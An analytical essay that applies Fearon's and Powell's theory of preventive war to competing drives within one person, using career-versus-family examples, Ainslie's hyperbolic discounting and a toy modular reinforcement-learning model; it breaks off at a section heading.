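# Anticipated power shifts and preventive conflict among an agent's internal drives

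## Why a drive might fight over influence it has not yet lost

Preventive conflict is conflict that one side starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists developed the theory for states. The same reasoning may apply inside an agent with several drives, which are components that favour some outcomes over others and can influence what the agent does.

A person in their early thirties might have a career drive and a family drive. For now, the career drive determines which city they live in, how late they work and whether they go for the next promotion. The person expects this to change, having watched slightly older friends have children and then turn down the travel they used to compete for. The family drive is therefore the rising drive, and the career drive is the declining one. Suppose the person signs up for six years of postings abroad, in good part because the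 postings will make it hard to start a family. The person will also lose sleep and several friendships, and the postings will help their career little more than a job at home would. This is preventive suppression, in which a declining drive takes damaging action now because its rival will probably be stronger later.

(Talk of a drive expecting or accepting something is shorthand. The person does the forecasting, and a drive accepts an arrangement if the arrangement serves that drive's ends at least as well as a struggle would.)

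It isn't obvious why the two drives would ever fight, because they could share the person's time. Work could have the weekdays and family the weekends, with the proportions changing over the years, and both would avoid the damage of a fight.

### The puzzle of costly fights

Fearon (1995) asked the same question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Wars are destructive, so whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree to it without fighting. Rational leaders know this beforehand. Fearon objected that most of the usual explanations of war cover why fighting might look attractive but not what stops the two sides from finding a deal they would both prefer.

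In his illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, and both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. This range exists because fighting is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

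When one side is stronger, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting shifts but does not disappear. Let p be the rising side's influence, meaning its probability of winning a fight for control. In Fearon's model, with the harm from fighting measured as a share of the prize, a division is better for both sides than fighting if it gives the rising side more than p minus its own harm and less than p plus the other side's harm. A weak family drive would get a small share, perhaps one weekend a month, but both it and the career drive would still prefer that to a fight.

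The result assumes that there is some true probability of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute can be divided finely. The last assumption looks the most doubtful for drives. A person can divide evenings and money between drives, but either has a child or does not. Fearon thought real indivisibility was rare among states, because they can trade across issues, take turns or draw lots, and he noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to hand out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that even when an issue is indivisible, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting, but they cannot bind themselves to those agreements. A person could toss a coin over whether to have a child, but the drive that lost would have as much influence as before and could still contest the result.

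### A promise that will not hold

Fearon found two good answers to his puzzle. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about it. The second applies even when neither side has private information, and it is the one that matters for preventive conflict.

Powell's argument assumes complete information, which for drives would mean that both know each other's aims and strength, what each would lose by fighting, and the coming shift. Nobody thinks this is realistic as a general description of states. Powell starts there to rule out misunderstanding as an explanation and see what conflict remains. He also pointed to civil wars that continue for years after both sides have learned exactly what the other can do, which bluffing explains poorly.

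In the traditional account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears that the rising state will attack it later. Fearon objected that the rising state, which is still weak and would do badly in a war now, has every reason to prevent this by offering concessions both now and in the future. The declining state rejects the offer because it can't rely on the promise of future concessions. Once the rising state has grown strong, it will be able to demand more, and it will do so.

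Applying this argument to drives instead of states extends Fearon's work. In an example with invented numbers, the person's next ten years consist of two halves, each with 100 units of free time. If the drives fight, the winner controls all the remaining time, and each drive loses the equivalent of 20 units to the struggle. The family drive would have a 0.1 probability of winning a fight now and a 0.8 probability in five years.

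If the career drive fights now, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning 200 units and loses 20 by fighting, for an expected gain of 160. If it waits, it gets at most 100 units in the first half, even if the family drive concedes everything. Fighting in the second half would give it a 20 per cent chance of winning 100 units, less the 20 lost by fighting, for an expected gain of zero. The family drive can therefore take the whole second half unopposed, which leaves the career drive with at most 100 units in total.

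| What happens | Career drive gets | Family drive gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 160 | 0 |
| Peace, with no way to bind the future | 100 | 100 |
| Peace, with 70 units of the second half guaranteed to career | 170 | 30 |

Both drives prefer the last row to the first. But the guarantee in the last row is not credible, because in five years the family drive will no longer want to hand over 70 units to a rival that can't force it to. Without that guarantee, the career drive gets 160 units by fighting and 100 by not fighting, so it fights, and the struggle destroys 40 units that the two could have shared.

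The career drive also has a commitment problem of its own, which Fearon noticed in states. If it could commit now to fighting in the second half rather than giving way, its bargaining position would not collapse and it could safely wait. It can't make that commitment, because by then giving way will leave it no worse off than fighting.

The more a drive values the future, the more reason it has to sacrifice present benefits by fighting over influence it expects to lose. In Fearon's model, states discount the future, so a benefit one period later counts for only a fraction δ of the same benefit now, with δ close to 1 for a patient state. The table sets δ at 1. A career drive with δ below one third would take its 100 units in the first half and accept the loss in the second, because that later loss would count for too little to justify a fight.

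In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, so it may fight even if it expects no attack. The career drive in the example has no reason to think that the family drive will ever start a struggle. The two sides can also fight without either being greedy, deceitful or mistaken. They can agree completely about who is strong now and who will be strong later, and this shared expectation contributes to the conflict.

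Fearon's account of 1914 gives decent support to the idea that fear of losing power contributes to war, but only weak support to the idea that it is enough to cause one. Fearon quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but his own reading of 1914 was more careful. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and a Russian promise to hold back in the Balkans would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. Yet the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so Fearon concluded that the preventive motive made them readier to risk war but did not produce the war by itself. A claim about drives can hardly start with better support than the claim about states. Powell specified how large and how fast a shift must be before peace fails, using a condition that compares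 the shift with what the sides would save by not fighting.

### Preventive and pre-emptive action

*Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), separates two often-confused terms, "pre-emptive" and "preventive" war, by what the attacker fears. A pre-emptive war forestalls an immediate attack and makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage. A preventive war forestalls a long-term change in the balance of power and does not require a first-strike advantage.

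Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a peace, neither can trust the other enough to turn his back. In Fearon's model, no peaceful outcome is stable once striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

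The equivalent for the two drives would be a race to commit. Suppose an employer wants an answer about the overseas posting by Friday, and the person's partner has just suggested looking at houses. Whichever drive gets the person to commit first wins, because the other then faces a decision already made. This race can happen even if neither drive will be stronger next year than it is now. A personal rule that no big decision takes effect for a month would reduce the pressure to commit first, but it would not change the preventive motive.

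Fearon doubted that pure pre-emption causes many wars. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had believed in it through years of peace. He thought that first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of workable deals, which aggravates other causes of war. Powell found that pre-emptive and preventive war share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, and that in pre-emption the shift happens the moment one side lets the other move first. A person would still notice a difference between the two, since a race to commit has a deadline and preventive suppression can go on for years without one.

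### Limited warfare inside one person

All of this depends on the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements, a condition Fearon calls anarchy. States live in anarchy because there is no world government. One might object that a person has a self, which can decide that Sundays are for family and hold both drives to that decision.

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, has argued for decades that no ego sits above the other mental processes, coordinating them with authority over them. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (Ainslie, 2003) instead describes a marketplace in which options compete for control of behaviour according to the reward expected from them. What we call the ego emerges from this competition. Ainslie's argument starts from experiments on how people and animals value delayed rewards.

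Standard economic theory assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its remaining value with every year of delay. The experiments fit a different curve better. In hyperbolic discounting, the value V of a reward of size A after a delay D is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and much more slowly after that.

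The difference matters because, under hyperbolic discounting, the passage of time alone can reverse a preference. With k = 1 per year, a person choosing between $100 now and $200 in three years values the $100 at 100 and the $200 at 200 / 4 = 50, so they take the $100. If both rewards are six years further off, the $100 is worth 100 / 7, about 14, and the $200 is worth 200 / 10 = 20, so the person prefers to wait for the $200. Six years later, when the $100 is available immediately, they will change their mind. Exponential discounting can't cause this reversal because the extra delay shrinks both values by the same factor. If each year of delay takes away a quarter of the value, the $100 is worth more both today, by 100 to 84, and at six years' distance, by about 18 to 15.

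The dollar amounts come from Ainslie, whose report is quoted in Scott-Kakures's *Breakdown of Will*, a review of Ainslie's 2001 book of the same name. He reports that more than half of a roomful of people usually take the $100 now, and that virtually everyone picks the $200 in the distant version. A show of hands about hypothetical cheques is weak evidence, but Ainslie and Monterosso's *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* cites an experiment by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein in which more than ninety per cent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier cash award to a larger, later one as the delay to both grew. Animals show the same pattern, and Ainslie gives those results special weight because animals don't know what the experimenter hopes to find. This was the evidence as of 2003, when the exact shape of the curve was already disputed. The economist David Laibson proposed a curve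 that lowers the value of everything that isn't immediate and discounts exponentially after that. Ainslie thought it fitted the data worse, but he granted that it roughly explains why people restrict their own future choices. Either curve is enough for the question of inner conflict, since both make preferences reverse.

When a person's preferences reverse on a schedule, the motive that prevails now will face opposition later. Scott-Kakures illustrates this with the journals of the writer John Cheever, who loathed his drinking in the small hours and reached for the whiskey each noon. A morning plan not to drink can last only if it includes some way of dealing with the desire that returns at noon. Ainslie makes the general point that an option that dominates now "must include means of forestalling" the rival options that will probably dominate later. Those means range from appetite-altering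 drugs to personal rules. Some of this behaviour is primitive enough to appear in animals. In experiments that Ainslie reviews, they sometimes choose, well in advance, an option that stops the smaller, earlier reward from becoming available.

Ainslie (2001), in *Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests*, calls the resulting relationship limited warfare, a term for any parties that have some incompatible goals and some in common. Countries compete for trade advantages but want to avoid a trade war. A husband wants the mountains and his wife wants the shore, but neither wants to ruin the holiday by fighting about it. Today a person wants to be sober tomorrow night, and tomorrow night will want to be drunk, but at neither time wants to become an alcoholic. The shared wish to avoid alcoholism gives the person's successive states of mind a reason to bargain, much as the losses from war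 do for Fearon's countries.

The word "bargaining" is disputable. In Ainslie's account, a person sticks to a diet because each lapse sets a precedent that makes later lapses likelier, so today's self has a stake in setting a good example. Scott-Kakures presses an objection from the philosopher Michael Bratman. My having abstained yesterday is evidence about what I will do today, but it is hard to see how it gives me a reason to abstain. If Bratman is right, Ainslie has described self-prediction rather than negotiation. Preventive suppression can happen without negotiation, though, because it only requires a motive that dominates now to shape behaviour against one that will dominate later, which laboratory animals can do.

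### Where Ainslie and Fearon part

Ainslie's forestalling resembles Fearon's preventive war, but it comes from the shape of discounting rather than from shifting power. If everyone had exponential discount curves, Ainslie's conflict would disappear. Fearon's would remain, because his states already discount exponentially and their motives never change. If the balance of power were fixed instead, Fearon's preventive motive would disappear, but a conflict like Cheever's over drinking at noon would remain.

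The person in the example could have either problem, or both. They may plan at breakfast to leave work at five for a family dinner, then stay until nine because at ten to five the unfinished report is right in front of them. This is the kind of reversal Ainslie describes. Their preference will reverse again by bedtime, and no drive will have gained lasting strength. In contrast, the person who signs up for the postings abroad faces a change that will take years and may never reverse, and they could face it even if they valued every future year consistently.

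The parties also differ, since Ainslie's are mostly successive states of one person, where a later state can never literally retaliate against an earlier one, while Fearon's exist at the same time and can fight immediately. Bénabou and Pycia provide some precedent for simultaneous parties within a person. They showed that a well-known economic model of temptation is equivalent to a costly lobbying game between two subselves, a Planner and a Doer. However, they were studying how to represent self-control, and an expected change in the strength of the two subselves is a separate question.

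Searches of preprints and the wider web found no work that applies Powell's condition directly to drives. The closest is Tingley's *Rising Power on the Mind*, which examines whether individuals respond to shifting power as models of war assume, but the rivals in it are whole people. Powell's work offers some encouragement for extending the condition to drives, since his models of coups and civil wars show the same mechanism between factions inside a single state. Drives are one level below factions, and extending the mechanism to them is a large step because Fearon's theory treats each side as a unit with settled aims and a known chance of winning. An observer can count a faction's members and weapons, but applying the theory to drives first requires defining what counts as a fight, what the winner would get and what would be lost by fighting.

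## Describing the drives as bargainers

Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on nuclear deterrence, sat on an American scientific committee on substance abuse from 1976 to 1982 and came to treat self-control as a contest between two selves. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces this change and concludes that Schelling reproduced the logic of military conflict within the self.

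In the pair of lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) says only that people act as if two selves took turns in command, and he leaves open whether two selves really exist. Someone who puts the alarm clock across the room is treating tomorrow's sleeper like another person they don't trust to get up. Applying Powell's model to drives requires only this "as if" claim. The model is worth using if it predicts what a person does better than a simpler account would. Schelling's lectures don't show that it will, since he gave neither self a probability of winning.

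### Setting up the model

Powell's bargainers divide a flow of benefits that arrives in equal portions, one per period, and he sets the size of each portion at 1. For the person choosing between postings abroad and a family, each portion is control over one year's time and attention. It should include only the hours that the two drives would spend differently, because counting the rest would overstate how much is in dispute. That leaves out sleep and the paid work that both drives depend on for money.

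A drive counts as a player if it can sometimes get the person to do something that changes their later options. The family drive qualifies because it can lead the person to move in with a partner or turn down a job. A vague regret about never having learned the piano is not a player if it never leads the person to act.

Fighting then means taking an action that sacrifices something and mainly affects which drive controls later years. Signing up for the six years of postings is fighting in this sense, but staying late on Thursday to finish a report is not, since it only uses up some of this year's hours. The family drive can fight too, for example by letting a professional licence lapse so that the old career is hard to resume.

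In Powell's formula, a fight permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefit in every later period. Many inner struggles instead do all their damage in a single year. If the person's discount factor δ is 0.95, all the years from now on are together worth 20 times this one, so ruining one whole year destroys a twentieth of the total, the same as a permanent d of 0.05. Powell noticed that the distinction matters most for patient parties. As δ approaches 1, a one-off loss shrinks towards zero as a share of the total, while a permanent loss of a tenth remains a tenth.

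The last thing to specify is how long a victory lasts, because Powell's winner takes the whole flow for ever and few drives manage that. At a δ of 0.95, six years of complete control are worth about 5.3, or 26 per cent of the permanent prize of 20. The postings would therefore be a rather small victory for a person of twenty-two, because the family drive could return at twenty-eight with most of its prospects intact, but for a person of thirty-six the same six years might decide the outcome permanently.

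### Powell's four requirements

Powell listed four features of situations in which an expected shift in power can make bargaining fail. He had states and political factions in mind, so applying the features to drives extends his work.

The parties must be unable to commit themselves to future divisions. Powell mentions anarchy between states, and also that one Congress can't bind the next. The second is closer to the case of a person, who has as much authority next year as this year. Schelling found that the law offers almost no help. A promise needs a second party, who can always release the promiser, so a person who makes a promise to themselves can cancel it whenever they like. People get round this by bringing in someone with an interest in holding them to their word. For example, a man who wants discipline can enlist, because the army has its own reasons to enforce the contract. So drives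 can't commit themselves to a future division unless an outsider, such as an employer or a partner, will enforce it.

Each party must also be able to use its power to lock in a share. Powell's examples include coups, preventive attacks, and a governing party that places a policy within the bureaucracy so that its successors can't easily change it. A drive's options look more like the last of these. A drive could lock in a share through a long contract or a sterilisation, but not through a resolution to put work first, because the family drive can get the person to drop it over a weekend. The lock-in payoff M includes only what the other drive can't undo. Inner conflicts probably fail this requirement more often than the other three, since most of what people do to themselves is reversible.

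Using power must be wasteful. The postings are wasteful because they harm the person and barely help the career. If they were the best career move anyway, the career drive would simply be using its influence.

Finally, the lock-in payoffs, meaning what each drive could secure by fighting, must change over time. They can change independently of how strongly the person feels. Schelling points out that his interest in dinner is lowest just after breakfast, and nobody would call that a struggle. A person might long for children far more at forty than at thirty and still be no more likely to act on it. The family drive could also gain influence while the longing stays the same, because a partner has begun to press the question or a promotion has made shorter hours possible.

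### The running example in numbers

Powell's tests need yearly figures, so each period is now a year instead of the five-year halves in the earlier example. The family drive's probability of winning, p, is 0.3 this year and 0.7 from next year on. Fighting destroys a fraction d = 0.1 of the benefit, and δ is 0.95. All four figures are invented.

A p of 0.3 means that the family drive has a three-in-ten chance of winning a fight now, which is related to its share of the person's time but is not the same thing. By Powell's formula for the range of acceptable deals, if influence were not going to shift, both drives would prefer giving the family drive anywhere from 27 to 37 per cent over fighting. At a p of 0.7, the range is 63 to 73 per cent. So a person who gives family about a third of the contested hours without much inner strain has some reason to set p at 0.3. A jump to 0.7 within a year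 is large and would need an event such as moving in with someone who wants children soon.

The person can't repeat the fight to measure p, so they have to estimate it from a handful of past decisions. An honest estimate might be a range, such as 0.2 to 0.4 for today and a wider one for next year. The estimate may also depend on where they are when they make it. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a blog post from a research mentorship programme, describes Bob, a vegan who also prides himself on being a good family member. His veganism prevails without a contest in the supermarket, but it may not at Christmas, when his family has cooked him a chicken. The post proposes that a preference draws part of its power from how strongly the situation brings it to mind. If that is right, the relevant p is the one for the place where the person will make the decisive choice, which for the postings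 is probably the office.

With d at 0.1, a fight would do as much harm as losing two years of contested time. The person can list some of the losses, such as friendships that won't survive six years of moving, but d is also a guess because they can't observe how those friendships would have fared at home.

A δ of 0.95 means that a year's benefit counts for half as much when it is between thirteen and fourteen years away. Powell assumes an endless flow of benefits, although people die, but the distortion is limited because 87 per cent of the total value falls within the first forty years. A more serious problem is that the discounting experiments Ainslie reviews favour a hyperbola, under which no single δ is right for both next year and the year after next. Powell also gives both parties the same δ, but two drives may differ a good deal in how far ahead their satisfactions lie.

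With these figures, a drive that wins with probability p can lock in

M = p(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

which for the family drive this year is 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 5.4. The unit is one full year of contested time, valued as of the moment of fighting.

| | This year | From next year on |
|---|---|---|
| Family drive's probability of winning | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Family drive's lock-in payoff | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Career drive's lock-in payoff | 12.6 | 5.4 |
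| Total benefit available | 20 | 20 |
| Bargaining surplus | 2 | 2 |

The bargaining surplus is the total minus both lock-in payoffs, and here it equals what a fight would destroy. Powell's one-step test compares this surplus with the rise in the family drive's lock-in payoff.

### Can a drive bargain at all?

A drive can't work out a lock-in payoff, but on Ainslie's account it doesn't need a strategy, because reward is enough to select behaviour that blocks a rival. Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, defend their model of inner conflict in a similar way. They cite a large literature in game theory and biology in which short-sighted agents that merely adapt typically end up making the same best responses to one another as calculating agents would.

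Adaptation takes repetition, though. A drinker has had thousands of evenings on which precautions could succeed or fail, but most people face the change from career to family only once or twice, so trial and error can't have taught the career drive much about it. The foresight has to come from the person, and whether it reaches the drives is an empirical question. The reply from selection therefore works well for habits but is much weaker for the shift in the running example.

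Preventive conflict may require only one drive to look ahead. Schelling reports the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that typically only one of the two selves plans, while the other is absorbed in the present episode. A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* argues similarly that when someone wakes up hungover, the motive to be productive has reason to disable the motive to drink, which doesn't care enough about the future to resist. The commenter infers that the long-term motive should eventually win, but concedes that plenty of people go on drinking at parties for years, perhaps because the motive to drink is not so short-sighted after all. If it were that short-sighted, the morning's precautions would be one-sided control, and Powell's model would add little, because a motive with no stake in the future has no reason to offer or keep a bargain about it.

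Another difficulty is that some drives are never active at the same time. Schelling thought that selves that take turns play a strategic game but find it hard to negotiate, because they can't be present together and have no mediator. He imagined each self appointing an attorney who could make and enforce a bargain, and noted that no court would recognise the arrangement.

At a conference in 2003, Ainslie used an imaginary game to illustrate how parties who never negotiate might still cooperate. He would go along the rows of the audience, and each person would say "cooperate" or "defect". A defector would get one euro, while a cooperator would earn ten cents for everyone in the room, themselves included. The game would end at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. No one would play twice, so no one could punish a defector. But each player would have seen the earlier moves and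 would set an example for later players. Defecting would immediately gain a player ninety cents, but the player would lose money overall if the example led more than nine people to defect who would otherwise have cooperated.

This was a thought experiment. When Ainslie and two colleagues tried the game for real money with a roomful of recovering addicts, social pressure evidently mattered more than the payments. The game is also a poor guide to power shifts because every player faces the same choice, whereas a rising drive that can soon take what it wants has less to lose from a bad precedent than a declining drive does.

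Drives that can't negotiate can still come into preventive conflict. A declining drive that receives no offer has, if anything, more reason to fight than one that receives an offer it can't rely on. Alternation does change the setup, because control passes back and forth between drives and can't be divided within each year. The career and family drives mostly avoid the problem of alternation, since both are active on an ordinary Sunday, when the person is at lunch with a partner and wondering about their email.

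The drives' shared body raises a different doubt. In Powell's simplest formula, the loser gets nothing ever again, but one drive can't eliminate another as one state can, and whatever harms the person harms both drives. That harm should be included in d. If a fight would ruin the person altogether, d is close to 1, neither drive can secure anything by starting a fight, and the lock-in payoffs fall to nearly zero.

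Because the losing drive survives, the formula has to change. The change can follow Powell's account of two factions inside one country, where the faction in power has to leave the other a minimum share so that it won't attempt a coup. Bob's guilt could work like this if he donates to an animal charity after eating the chicken. Suppose the losing drive always keeps a fifth of the contested time. The family drive's lock-in payoff then rises from 6.84 to 11.16 when its influence grows, an increase of 4.32 rather than 7.2, while the bargaining surplus stays at 2. A power shift therefore matters less when the drives share a life. If the loser kept half, winning would be worth no more than losing, and the shift wouldn't matter at all.

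### A chooser above the drives

If Ainslie is wrong about the ego, and a chooser with settled aims allocates the agent's time, then the drives have nothing to fight over.

Schelling accepted that a "timeless superself" normally looks over a person's changing wants and treats them evenhandedly. For example, someone who expects to want a film tonight makes sure the hotel room has a television. But Schelling, expecting the same thing, would sometimes ask for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He thought the superself was missing in cases like this. Two other writers, Gordon Winston and Howard Margolis, kept the superself in their accounts, and Schelling wasn't sure whether they disagreed with him about people or only about method.

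Liu and colleagues model a person as three players, one of them a referee with limited powers. Hot is impulsive, Cold takes a broader view, and Ego, the referee, decides how much each can spend. Ego moves first, giving a fraction φ of the person's resources, which could be money, time or attention, to Cold and the rest to Hot. Hot and Cold then each buy some mixture of a tempting good, such as chocolate, and an ordinary one. Because they share a body, both benefit from everything either one buys. Ego has no tastes of its own and maximises a weighted average of the other two players' satisfaction, with fixed weights.

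In the paper's worked example, Cold wants 40 per cent of total spending to go on the tempting good and Hot wants 70 per cent. If Cold controls less than 30 per cent of the budget, Hot can get its favourite mixture by topping up whatever Cold has bought. If Cold controls more than 60 per cent, it can get its own favourite in the same way. Between those limits neither can, and each spends its whole budget on the good it cares about more. Ego always chooses a split between the limits, because at either limit one player has its ideal mixture and loses almost nothing from a small move away from it, while the other gains noticeably. Both players end up somewhat frustrated, and each buys more one-sidedly than it would in sole charge.

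Ego keeps the peace partly because the model leaves out two threats to it. Hot and Cold can spend their budgets but cannot seize control of the allocation, and the game is played once, so Ego never has to honour a promise after the balance of power has shifted. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a version that runs over time, in which Ego can adjust the allocation only gradually. They think it might help explain how people mature or struggle to quit smoking.

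The running example illustrates what an allocator would have to do to remove the commitment problem. By fighting this year, the career drive can secure the equivalent of 63 per cent of the contested time in every future year. To make peace equally good for the career drive, an allocator using a constant division would have to reserve 63 per cent for it every year. From next year, though, the family drive could secure 63 per cent by fighting, so the allocator would need to be strong enough to stop that drive from making the person quit the job. The allocator's weights would also have to stay fixed as the family drive grew, and that future stability would have to influence the career drive's present behaviour.

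Stable weights are a strong assumption. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Cherchye and colleagues, who found that people's purchases of healthy food decline from January to December each year and explained this with a chooser whose weights on a healthy and an unhealthy self vary over time. The change in the chooser's weights is itself a power shift, so the chooser is not independent of it. *The Mind as an Operating System*, a 2026 conference abstract, treats the self as a way of governing many subsystems. It argues that a configuration absorbed from parents or built as a defence can capture the executive position while the person continues to feel coherent and authentic. The abstract offers predictions but no data. If such capture does happen, drives can also fight over the position of allocator.

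Liu and colleagues note that if Ego were more powerful, caring about the purchases themselves and choosing them directly, the satisfaction of Hot and Cold would make no difference. The person would then be the single rational chooser described in textbooks. Some people may come close to this on some questions, and a model of bargaining drives isn't needed to explain their choices there.

### When not to use the model

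The model is the wrong tool if any of the following is true.

- The person wants their later preference to be in charge when the time comes. Someone who books a skiing holiday in summer is planning for a change of mood and has no reason to resist it.
- The drives want mostly the same things, so that almost no time is in dispute.
- One drive will grow in feeling but not in its ability to change what the person does.
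- Neither drive can do anything now that the other couldn't easily reverse.
- The supposed act of suppression is what the declining drive would have favoured even if its rival were never going to grow. It then wastes nothing.
- Someone outside the person will enforce the division, and neither drive can get the person to dismiss them.
- One of the drives is entirely indifferent to the future.
- The person is undecided because they lack information. Somebody who has never lived abroad or looked after a child may learn more from trying it for a month than from any account of their drives.
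- A stable chooser already controls the contested time and will still control it after the shift.

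## Checking whether the drives can foresee the shift

Powell's bargainers know how large the coming shift is and when it will arrive, but a person's drives may not. If the career drive is going to lose most of its influence next year and nothing in the person registers this, there is no reason for preventive suppression, however large the shift.

Today's choice could reflect next year's change in several ways. The person may forecast the change and act on the career drive's behalf. The person may have learned from experience to value each option by what usually follows it, including the times when another drive took over. Or a habit may persist because it happens to keep a rival drive weak, even though nobody predicted the change.

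Forecasts, learned values and habits differ in how quickly they respond to news. If the person's employer announces that anyone can work a four-day week from January, a forecast can change that afternoon. Learned values change only once the person has lived through some shorter weeks, and an established habit may last for months after it has stopped being rewarding.

### Forecasting one's own wants

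In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue that people consistently exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. They call this error projection bias.

The error appears even over a single week. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked people to choose between healthy snacks, such as fruit, and junk food. The participants would get the snack a week later, either in the late afternoon, when they would be hungry, or at a time when they would not. Their hunger at the moment of choosing should have been irrelevant, since it would have passed by then, but it had a significant effect on what they chose.

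People have been hungry in the late afternoon many times, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result. Someone who has never had children would presumably be no better at predicting how they will feel about them. But people have little reason to think hard about a choice as trivial as a snack, and the experiment concerned wants, whereas Powell's test requires a forecast of influence.

In the running example, the family drive's probability of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and its lock-in payoff rises from 5.4 to 12.6. If the person forecasts only half of this change, they expect a probability of 0.5 and a lock-in payoff of 9. The expected rise in payoff is then 3.6 rather than 7.2, which still exceeds the bargaining surplus of 2. If they forecast only a quarter of the change, they expect a probability of 0.4 and a payoff of 7.2. The expected rise of 1.8 is less than the surplus, so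 a fight no longer looks worthwhile, but only because the person underestimates the shift.

Projection bias skews the forecast towards the person's current feelings. At the office, where the career drive has most control, the person will expect the family drive to stay weak. After a weekend with a friend's newborn, they will expect it to become much stronger, but the career drive then has the least power to make them sign anything. If a drive's influence rises and falls with the person's feelings in this way, projection bias should make preventive suppression rarer than Powell's model implies. Nobody seems to have tested this.

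The same bias can also produce behaviour that looks like preventive suppression. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that it leads to misguided purchases of durable goods. Similarly, a person might sign a six-year contract because they assume they will always care about work as much as they do now. This is nearly the opposite of preventive suppression, which requires the person to expect the family drive to grow. An observer can't tell the two apart from the signature alone and would have to find out what the person expected.

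A person can partly avoid projection bias by watching what happens to other people instead of imagining their own future feelings. The person in the running example did this with slightly older friends. This method has its own bias, because friends who turned down travel after having children are more noticeable than friends who never had children.

Drives that grow when a person indulges them may be especially hard to forecast. Loewenstein and colleagues show that when consumption strengthens a taste, projection bias leads people to consume too much early in life. As time passes, they also spend more and save less than they had planned.

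### Values that include a future loss of control

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers in this field have built agents from modules that resemble drives fairly closely. In the design from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each module has its own rewards. For every available action, it supplies a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward it will collect if the agent takes that action now. An arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

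A Q-value depends on what the agent does after the first action, so learning it requires some assumption about who will choose the later ones. A common learning rule, Q-learning, moves a module's estimate towards

r + δ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and "max" selects whichever next action a′ is best for this module. Researchers call the rule off-policy because the behaviour it evaluates need not be the behaviour the agent follows. Another rule, Sarsa, moves the estimate towards

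r + δ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent really took next, whichever module favoured it. This makes Sarsa on-policy.

Russell and Zimdars report that an agent whose modules all use Sarsa reaches the best overall policy, while one whose modules use Q-learning does not. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) explain in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning falls short because each module's values assume the agent will always take the action that module rates highest, even though no module directly controls the agent.

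A small example with invented numbers applies this to a power shift. An agent has a career module and a family module, and the example covers two years without discounting.

- This year the agent either stays in its present job or signs up for a posting. Staying is worth 10 to the career module this year and nothing to the family module.
- If the agent stays, next year it chooses between work, worth 10 to career and 0 to family, and home, worth 0 to career and 10 to family.
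- If it signs, the career module gets 8 in each year, the family module gets nothing, and there is no choice next year.

The arbitrator multiplies each module's Q-values by a weight that represents that module's influence. Career has a weight of 0.7 this year and 0.3 next year, and family has the reverse. (The changing weights are an addition to Russell and Zimdars' design.) Next year, home will score 7 and work 3, so an agent that stays will choose home.

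With Q-learning, the career module assigns staying a value of 10 + 10 = 20, because it counts next year's work option even though the agent won't take it. With Sarsa, it assigns staying a value of 10 + 0 = 10. Under either rule, the career module values signing at 16, and the family module values staying at 10 and signing at 0.

| Learning rule and influence | Career's value for staying | Career's value for signing | Weighted total for staying | Weighted total for signing | Agent's choice |
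|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, influence shifts | 20 | 16 | 17 | 11.2 | Stay |
| Sarsa, influence shifts | 10 | 16 | 10 | 11.2 | Sign |
| Sarsa, influence stays at 0.7 and 0.3 | 20 | 16 | 14 | 11.2 | Stay |

The agent signs only if its influence weights are going to shift and its career module has learned from what the agent actually does. Signing is wasteful, since the two modules would get 20 units in total from staying but only 16 from signing. Russell and Zimdars' favourable result for Sarsa doesn't apply to this agent, because their arbitrator maximises the same sum at every step, whereas this agent's arbitrator changes its weights halfway through.

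A Sarsa module has to experience the loss of control before its values can include it. Suppose the career module starts out valuing staying at 20, and each run through the two years moves that value halfway to the true figure of 10. The value falls to 15, then 12.5, then 11.25, and the agent signs only on the fourth run. A person lives through their thirties only once, although they may generalise from smaller episodes, such as an earlier relationship that cut into their work.

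### What modules do without foresight

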